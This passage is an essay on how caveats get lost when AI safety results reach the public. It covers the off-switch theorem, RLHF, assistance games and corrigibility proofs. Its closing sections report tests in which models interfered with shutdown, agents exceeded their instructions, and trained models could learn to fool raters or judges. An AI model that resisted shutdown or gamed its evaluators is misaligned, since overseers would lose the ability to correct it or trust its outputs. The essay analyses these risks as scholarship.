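Readers and editors tolerate caveats fairly well, but many caveats never reach them. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the research papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. Between 33 and 40 percent of the releases went beyond the papers, depending on the kind of claim. The news usually went too far when the press release did:

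| Kind of exaggeration | Share of news that exaggerated when the release did | Share of news that exaggerated when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Claims of cause from correlations | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animals or cells | 86% | 10% |

These are associations, so another factor could explain part of them. For example, a scientist who oversells a result to the press office may also oversell it to reporters. Still, universities issued many of the exaggerations before any journalist was involved.

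Few of the releases included caveats. In a larger set that also covered journals' releases, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016) found caveats about cause and effect in 62 of the 428 releases that needed one. News outlets covered 63 percent of the releases with caveats and 47 percent of the rest. This gives no support to the fear that caveats prevent coverage, though it doesn't show that they attract it.

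Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this in a randomised trial with nine press offices, 312 press releases and 2,257 news items. Before each release went out, the researchers suggested more accurate wording for its main claim, a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, both of these, or only a trivial synonym change. The press office could accept or refuse.

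When the researchers had meant to add the extra sentence to a press release, 15 percent of news stories included it, compared with 10 percent when they hadn't. That difference could be chance. The trial had little power to detect an effect, because many releases in the comparison group already had such a sentence, and press offices used only 66 of the 111 that the researchers proposed. Adams and colleagues also compared the releases as published. The sentence appeared in 20 percent of news stories when the release included it and in practically none when it didn't. This second comparison wasn't randomised, but the explanation is fairly obvious, since journalists write from press releases.

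Journalists in the trial dropped a caveat about four times in five and almost never added one that was missing. If alignment writers behave similarly, the unqualified version of the off-switch argument in chapter 7 of *Human Compatible* is the worst version to quote.

Caution was more likely to reach the news when it was part of the claim itself. Headlines matched the strength of the evidence in 60 percent of cases when the press release's wording did, and in 32 percent when it didn't. The randomised comparison also showed a small but significant improvement, from 52 to 56 percent. A journalist can delete a separate caveat and leave the rest of the story unchanged, but has to rewrite the claim to remove "may" or "linked to".

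The strongest contrary evidence comes from social media. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score more than 2 million tweets about research for how uncertain they sounded. People shared the more uncertain ones less often. In an experiment with AI-written messages, people also said they would be less likely to share the more uncertain ones. So even if every writer kept every caveat, readers would share the bolder versions more often, and most people would see those.

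The habits of a publication also matter. Fiscutean and Rosu found in 2025 that both general and science publications used more words of uncertainty early in the COVID-19 pandemic than before it. When the pandemic was declared over, the science publications were still using more of them, but the general ones had returned to their old level.

These results leave some hope for caveats written as conditions rather than hedges. "This may let people switch off a robot" sounds unsure, but "A robot that trusts you will let you switch it off" sounds certain and still includes a condition. Stavrova and colleagues measured how certain a message sounds, so a confident sentence with a condition might avoid the penalty for hedging, though none of these studies tested this.

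### A theorem that kept its condition

At least one formal result about algorithms has reached general readers with its condition attached. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled black people high-risk much more often than white people. The company behind the program replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups.

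Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that these two standards of fairness conflict. A small example with invented numbers shows how:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk, and will reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Labelled high-risk, but won't reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| High-risk labels that are correct | 80% | 80% |
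| Reoffenders the score catches | 80% | 80% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 20% | 5% |

The score treats the groups alike in two respects, but someone in Group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label. Chouldechova's formula shows why no adjustment can fix this:

> share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled = (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × (wrong labels ÷ correct labels) × (share of reoffenders caught)

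If the labels are equally accurate in both groups and catch the same share of reoffenders, the last two factors are the same for both groups. The first factor depends on the base rate, meaning how common reoffending is in the group. That factor is 1 in Group A and 0.25 in Group B, so the results have to differ. They can match only if the groups have the same base rate or the score makes no mistakes, which makes the second factor zero. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan state their theorem for numerical scores instead of labels, with the same two exceptions.

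The result and its caveats fit in one sentence: a risk score can't meet all three fairness standards unless the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect. Brian Christian keeps the point about base rates when he tells the COMPAS story in *The Alignment Problem*. He could hardly have explained the conflict without it, because the difference in base rates makes the two sides' standards incompatible.

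The off-switch theorem makes a good story without its condition, so the condition is easier to lose, and losing it does more harm. "No score can meet all three standards" is almost always true in practice even when the exceptions are left out, because real groups nearly always have different base rates and real predictions are never perfect. But no real person judges every plan correctly, so without its condition the off-switch slogan applies to people whom the theorem doesn't cover.

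Readers can still misunderstand the fairness result when an explainer keeps the condition. "Mathematicians have proved that fairness is impossible" would still be wrong, because the proof concerns three numerical standards, not everything people mean by fairness. Selbst and colleagues' warning about the formalism trap applies even to a complete statement of the theorem.

### The case for leaving caveats out

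A title or back cover doesn't have enough space for the caveats, but a lecture does, since Russell explained the main condition of the off-switch theorem in about half a minute when someone asked. *Human Compatible* also had room, and it prints most of them. The real difficulty is that the full off-switch result depends on eight conditions, too many to fit in one sentence for general readers. A writer who can't include them all can still include the one that would most change what the reader believes.

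Some caveats, such as the exact point at which a robot stops deferring, seem to require mathematics. General readers don't need the formula if they are given the direction of the effect and one example, such as Neth's version of the hotel story.

Other conditions are harder to explain to general readers. When Turner and colleagues claim that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, "most" refers to a count of the ways to rearrange numbers among states. A writer can say so in plain English, but then has to explain why the rearrangements matter. Technical notation can cause problems too. In focus groups on breast cancer screening described in the 2019 review, a graph with a confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust in the information.

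A more serious worry is that a warning with caveats may not move anyone to act. Some evidence for this comes from *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, which reports parallel randomised trials in Norway and the United States on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. People who read about the uncertainty of the evidence, or saw a margin of error, were less likely to say they would wear glasses. In one Norwegian version, the margin of error also made the information seem less trustworthy, contrary to the older finding that error ranges do no harm. The American trial found no significant loss of trust.

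The researchers regard the weaker response as logical, because people have less reason to act when the benefits are less certain. That answer will satisfy writers who want to inform readers, but not those who are trying to prevent a catastrophe. Those writers can still argue for precaution without claiming certainty. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and if many machines would have a reason to resist being switched off, that is already a good reason to test whether they can be.

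Overstating a warning also causes problems later. A single machine that accepts shutdown refutes "a machine will resist being switched off", but not the claim that many machines will. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study by Batteux and others in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had heard about the uncertainty at the start.

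This argument applies differently to the three slogans. If space allows only one caveat, the slogan about uncertain machines needs it more than the one about resisting shutdown. It is a reassurance, and a reader who takes it too literally may think that someone has solved the problem, whereas taking the shutdown warning too literally will make a reader too careful.

### Three slogans with a condition restored

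The off-switch slogan kept part of one condition, "that is unsure of its goal", probably because the phrase describes the machine and is part of the sentence's subject. Dropping an "if" clause from the end of a sentence is easier than changing the subject, which requires rephrasing the sentence. The rewritten slogans below therefore put the most important condition or limit as close to the subject as possible.

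| Slogan | Rewritten slogan | Words, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that is unsure of its goal will let you switch it off. | A helpful machine that trusts your judgement over its own has reason to let you switch it off. | 14, 18 |
| A machine can learn what you want by watching what you do. | A machine that understands how you choose can narrow down what you want by watching you. | 12, 16 |
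| A machine will resist being switched off. | Many goals give a machine reason to stay on. | 7, 9 |

The new off-switch slogan no longer mentions uncertainty because trust already implies it. A robot that is certain about a plan can't expect the person to make a better decision than its own. Trust also accounts for the person's mistakes. If asking has no downside, Robbie defers to Harriet about the hotel exactly when he expects her decision to be better than his own. The slogan uses "has reason to" instead of "will" because the theorem is about an incentive.

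In the slogan, "helpful" has to describe a machine whose only aim is the person's own good, which is a lot to convey in one word. There is no room to add that nobody knows how to build such a machine reliably. The slogan also leaves out the burden of asking, the limit to a single decision, and the chance that the machine could learn more by staying on. Nor is there room to explain that the machine's distrust may be unjustified, as when Robbie has the wrong range of values for the hotel and overrules Harriet, leaving her worse off.

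In the slogan about learning from behaviour, "narrow down" allows for several reward functions that fit the same behaviour equally well. "Understands how you choose" is the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a learner needs. The sentence can't also convey that this understanding has to come partly from something other than the behaviour, or that the remaining ambiguity may be harmless on Harriet's usual walk to work but not after a new bridge opens.

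The slogan about staying on loses the most drama when the caveats are added. It could read "Many goals give a machine reason to stay on." "Many" is Bostrom's word, and "reason" allows for the machine having a stronger reason to do something else. Nine words are too few to explain which goals count, how far ahead the machine has to plan, or what it would lose by disabling its off switch. A writer with room for one more sentence could use the example of a coffee robot that leaves its switch alone because disabling it would make the coffee late.

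Nobody has tested these versions on readers. A useful test would measure whether readers understand the condition, as well as how cautious the writer sounds to them. Researchers could show each person one version of the off-switch slogan and then describe an owner who often presses the button by mistake. People who understood the condition should expect the robot to ignore her sometimes. A week later, researchers could ask the same people to explain the idea to a friend and check whether they still included the condition.

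### Publishing in layers

Conditions that don't fit in a slogan can go in a longer text that readers can easily find. *Human Compatible*, for example, puts its proof in an endnote. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote "Corrigibility" with others, went further in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short argument for general readers that machines much more intelligent than people would kill everyone. A companion website discusses each chapter at greater length and answers common objections.

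A website has room for far more caveats than a book, and its writers can correct mistakes as they are found. Readers who want to know why a machine couldn't simply be trained to accept shutdown can look up the answer, and others can skip it. *Too sure or not sure enough?* (Strydhorst and Landrum, 2026) suggests that trust may depend on whether the uncertainty scientists express matches what a knowledgeable audience will tolerate. If so, letting readers choose how much detail they want has an advantage over any single version.

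But far more people will see the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, than will read the book, and fewer still will visit the website. The book limits its claim to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and current understanding. The title contains an "if" but drops that limit, so it seems to cover every way of building superintelligence, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Adding two words, to make it "If anyone builds it this way", would have kept the limit.

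## Do the slogans describe the AI systems in use now?

Robbie has a probability for each of his guesses about what Harriet wants, and a rule to maximise her expected utility under those guesses. No designer has given a current chatbot either of these. Chatbots run on large language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text and then adjust using people's feedback. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply directly to such a system. The theorems about machines with known reward functions don't apply directly either, because nobody can say what goals, if any, a model has after training.

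### What a chatbot learns from feedback

Russell described this training in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 (CHAI, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). A model first learns to predict the next word in a text, then learns from conversations in which one paid person asks questions and another, playing the machine, answers them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), thousands of people rank possible answers. The system learns from these rankings to score the quality of an answer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

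Learning the score is much like inverse reinforcement learning, because the system treats the rankings as behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Russell called RLHF a special case of assistance games in his testimony. But the off-switch theorem assumes a robot that is still unsure what people want when it acts, and in RLHF the score usually serves as a fixed objective for the training that follows. A middling score may mean that every rater found an answer acceptable, or that half loved it and half hated it. The model gains nothing by finding out which, because the score is the same in both cases.

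Suppose a user asks for a hotel without giving a budget. The 60 percent of raters who want to save money give 8 points to booking a cheap hotel, and the rest give it 3, for an average of 6. All the raters give 5 points to asking about the budget, so training on single answers favours booking the cheap hotel. Over the whole conversation, asking first might be worth 7 points, 8 for the right hotel minus 1 for the delay, so a good player of an assistance game would ask.

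*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of RLHF and adds that raters can be fooled. If they reward an unhelpful answer because it looks good, the model learns to produce answers that look good. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, whether or not she notices a mistake.

The score is an objective for the training process, and the trained model doesn't necessarily adopt it, as Turner points out in a warning on his review of *Human Compatible*. Russell told the senators that language models might also pick up goals from the human writing they imitate, and that "we have no way to find out what they are." If a chatbot writes "I'm not sure what you want", that doesn't show that the chatbot is weighing possible human preferences, or that doing so would decide whether it accepts shutdown.

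### An assistance game in Minecraft

Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that modern training rewards a system for getting closer to a target, and that he saw no natural place in it to insert uncertainty about the goal. Russell replied that this was a problem for deep learning, not for AI in general. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games such as chess and Go, combines a neural network with an old-fashioned search through possible moves. Yudkowsky accepted that such programs can pursue a simple goal in a world their programmers fully understand, but doubted that anyone could make one pursue real paperclips in the world beyond its camera.

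AssistanceZero, whose authors include Russell and Dragan, extends AlphaZero to an assistance game. In the building game Minecraft, a person and an assistant work on a house whose plan only the person can see. The game has more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain a point when either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

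A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. In AssistanceZero, a network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a separate search uses these predictions to choose a move. The table compares it with assistants that had learned by imitation, all working with a simulated person.

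| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the person placed or removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts what a person would build | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, with further training to imitate an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. If a player broke a block or two off a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero responded by removing the rest of the excess blocks.

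These results show that a machine can act on explicit uncertainty about a person's goal in a fairly complicated setting. They don't show that this works better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared it only with imitation. The researchers thought raters would struggle to judge single Minecraft moves, such as a step to the left. The game also has no off switch. The training and test houses came from similar collections, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the assistant's prior excludes what the person wants.

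The experiment does offer some evidence on the rational human. The researchers tried several simulated people as training partners. One that learned to earn as many points as possible finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25 percent. It also predicted the real players' moves badly. The researchers chose a partner that combined planning with imitation of real players, which finished 26 percent in the same time.

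They also sketch how to train a chatbot this way. One language model would play a person with a hidden task, the chatbot would try to help over a whole conversation, and another model would judge whether the chatbot had succeeded. The chatbot would then have a reason to ask questions. But its reward would depend on the judge's verdict, so it could still gain by fooling the judge.

Theoretical work continued in 2026, with assumptions that would be hard to meet outside a model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* assumes that the human and the robot have the same prior over her goals and that each knows they share it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before the game starts. The assistant therefore can't change what the person wants, so the model excludes the behavior that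 Russell accused social media algorithms of in his testimony.

### Rewarding deference directly

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the assistant five separate scores instead of relying on uncertainty to make it defer. In order of priority, the scores are for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing its task. The higher priorities count for so much more that the task can't outweigh them. For example, if waiting gains the assistant 14 points over acting at once, and the task can make a difference of at most 2, the assistant scores higher by waiting for permission, whatever the task is.

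This assistant waits for approval even when it is certain that its plan is good, and even when the person often makes mistakes. By the same rule, a self-driving car would wait for approval from a toddler passenger. Nayebi's proof that the assistant defers does not assume that the human is rational, but the proof that deference benefits people needs a similar assumption. It assumes that the person switches the assistant off whenever, as far as she can tell, its plan is worse than being off. It also assumes that being off does no harm on average.

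A real system would have to learn the five scores from data. Nayebi proves that if the errors in the scores and in the assistant's planning are small enough, the assistant is unlikely to lie, act without approval or do something irreversible over a fixed number of rounds. The proof can't show how large those errors would be in an unfamiliar situation. Nayebi suggests ways to measure each score in current language models, but reports no experiments. In the abstract, Nayebi calls the design "the first implementable framework for corrigibility", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that it has already been implemented.

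Nayebi also proves that no general test can determine, for every assistant that someone might have tampered with, whether it will ever break these rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so a guarantee of this kind would have to come with a time limit, which anyone retelling the result could easily leave out.

### What Russell told the Senate

Russell didn't mention the off-switch theorem to the senators in 2023. His written testimony lists assistance games among several directions for research. In a footnote, he calls them a general framework for provably safe and beneficial AI, but says the technology is "far from sufficiently well developed" for regulators to require it. His spoken statement, printed in CHAI's *AI Regulation* (2023), leaves out the footnote but begins the same claim with "Eventually". Both versions present provable safety as a research programme, which is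 much more cautious than telling a TED audience that they would be "provably better off".

He also asked for a kill switch that operators must use if a system copies itself or breaks into other computers. The slogan about uncertain machines doesn't make such a switch unnecessary, because the theorem assumes that the switch already works and that the machine has a kind of uncertainty current systems weren't designed to have. Carey had drawn a similar conclusion in 2017 when he argued for a separate shutdown module.

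That December, Russell told a Senate forum in his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) that governments should require proofs that AI systems won't do certain unacceptable things, such as copying themselves. He called provably safe and beneficial AI a "long-term goal". A proof about a product on sale, unlike one about Robbie, would have to cover the system's actual workings, which Russell said were largely impossible to understand in language models.

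### Looser claims in public

Interviews leave less room for such distinctions. In CNN's *The amazing and frightening potential of AI* (2023), Russell said that "we may understand how to build perfectly safe general purpose AI", before asking what would stop a Dr. Evil from building a dangerous one. He probably meant "even if we understand". But CNN also displayed the line as a separate quotation, which could make readers think he was saying that researchers had nearly solved the problem.

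Later reports mostly present Russell's approach as a proposal. In Infobae's *Estamos jugando a la ruleta rusa* (2025), he suggests building machines whose basic aim is the future that people want, and which learn what that is by interacting with them. ERR's *TI pioneer*, from Estonia's public broadcaster, describes an AI that is never completely certain of its goal as a remedy for chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. It would serve all of humanity instead of one user. The remedy and the wider scope both go well beyond the off-switch theorem, which has one human and doesn't address false answers. The permanent uncertainty also differs from *Human Compatible*, where Robbie can become certain of what Harriet wants.

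The slogan is still in use. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell*, "corrigibility becomes a theorem rather than a constraint". The sentence includes the qualifier "Under the right conditions" but doesn't specify the conditions. A technical paper, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), is more careful. It concludes that preserving its off switch "can" be rational for a robot that is uncertain about the human's utility and treats her decision as evidence. However, its summary of the result also leaves out the human's reliability.

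By 2026, Russell was arguing mainly for stricter conditions on releasing AI. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he calls training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe". In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares AI to aircraft and says developers should have to demonstrate the necessary safety properties before release. Neither argument depends on the off-switch theorem. A regulator could demand evidence of safety whether or not assistance games turn out to be the best way to provide it.

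In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, Russell says that AI systems would "probably not" go along with being shut down, but his explanation of why machines would resist has changed too. The familiar argument is that a robot needs to stay on to fetch the coffee. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he instead explains that language models imitate people, who want to stay alive, and so are likely to acquire the same aim.

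The two explanations suggest different remedies. A machine that stays on only to finish its task might accept shutdown if someone changed the task, whereas a machine that had copied a wish to survive might still resist. Making that second machine uncertain about what Harriet wants would not remove its wish to survive. The slogan "a machine will resist being switched off" covers both cases, so people can keep repeating it after the argument behind it has changed.

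### When a model resists shutdown

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that, in recent tests, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while they still had a task to finish. AI companies have also disclosed incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions. Such behaviour is a good reason to worry about current systems, but it neither confirms nor refutes the theorems.

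A language model that disables a switch is a counterexample to the off-switch theorem only if it aims solely at one person's good and knows that she vetoes only bad plans. A model that shuts down when asked doesn't confirm the theorem, since it may have learned that people give obedient answers high scores. Turner and colleagues counted reward functions for agents that act optimally, so one trained model's behavior can't show whether their count is right.

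Even a machine much like Robbie, who ignores Harriet when he distrusts her judgement, could resist being switched off. Someone who saw only the refusal couldn't tell whether the machine distrusted the person's judgement, wanted to finish the booking, or wanted to stay on for its own sake.

Russell says "we know for a fact" that current systems have a strong self-preservation instinct. The tests he cites show behaviour, and inferring a goal from it is hard for the same reason as inferring Harriet's goals from her walk to work. Watching the model in a different situation could help, much as the new bridge did. If a model resists shutdown in the middle of a task but accepts it once the task is done, a general wish to survive becomes a less likely explanation.
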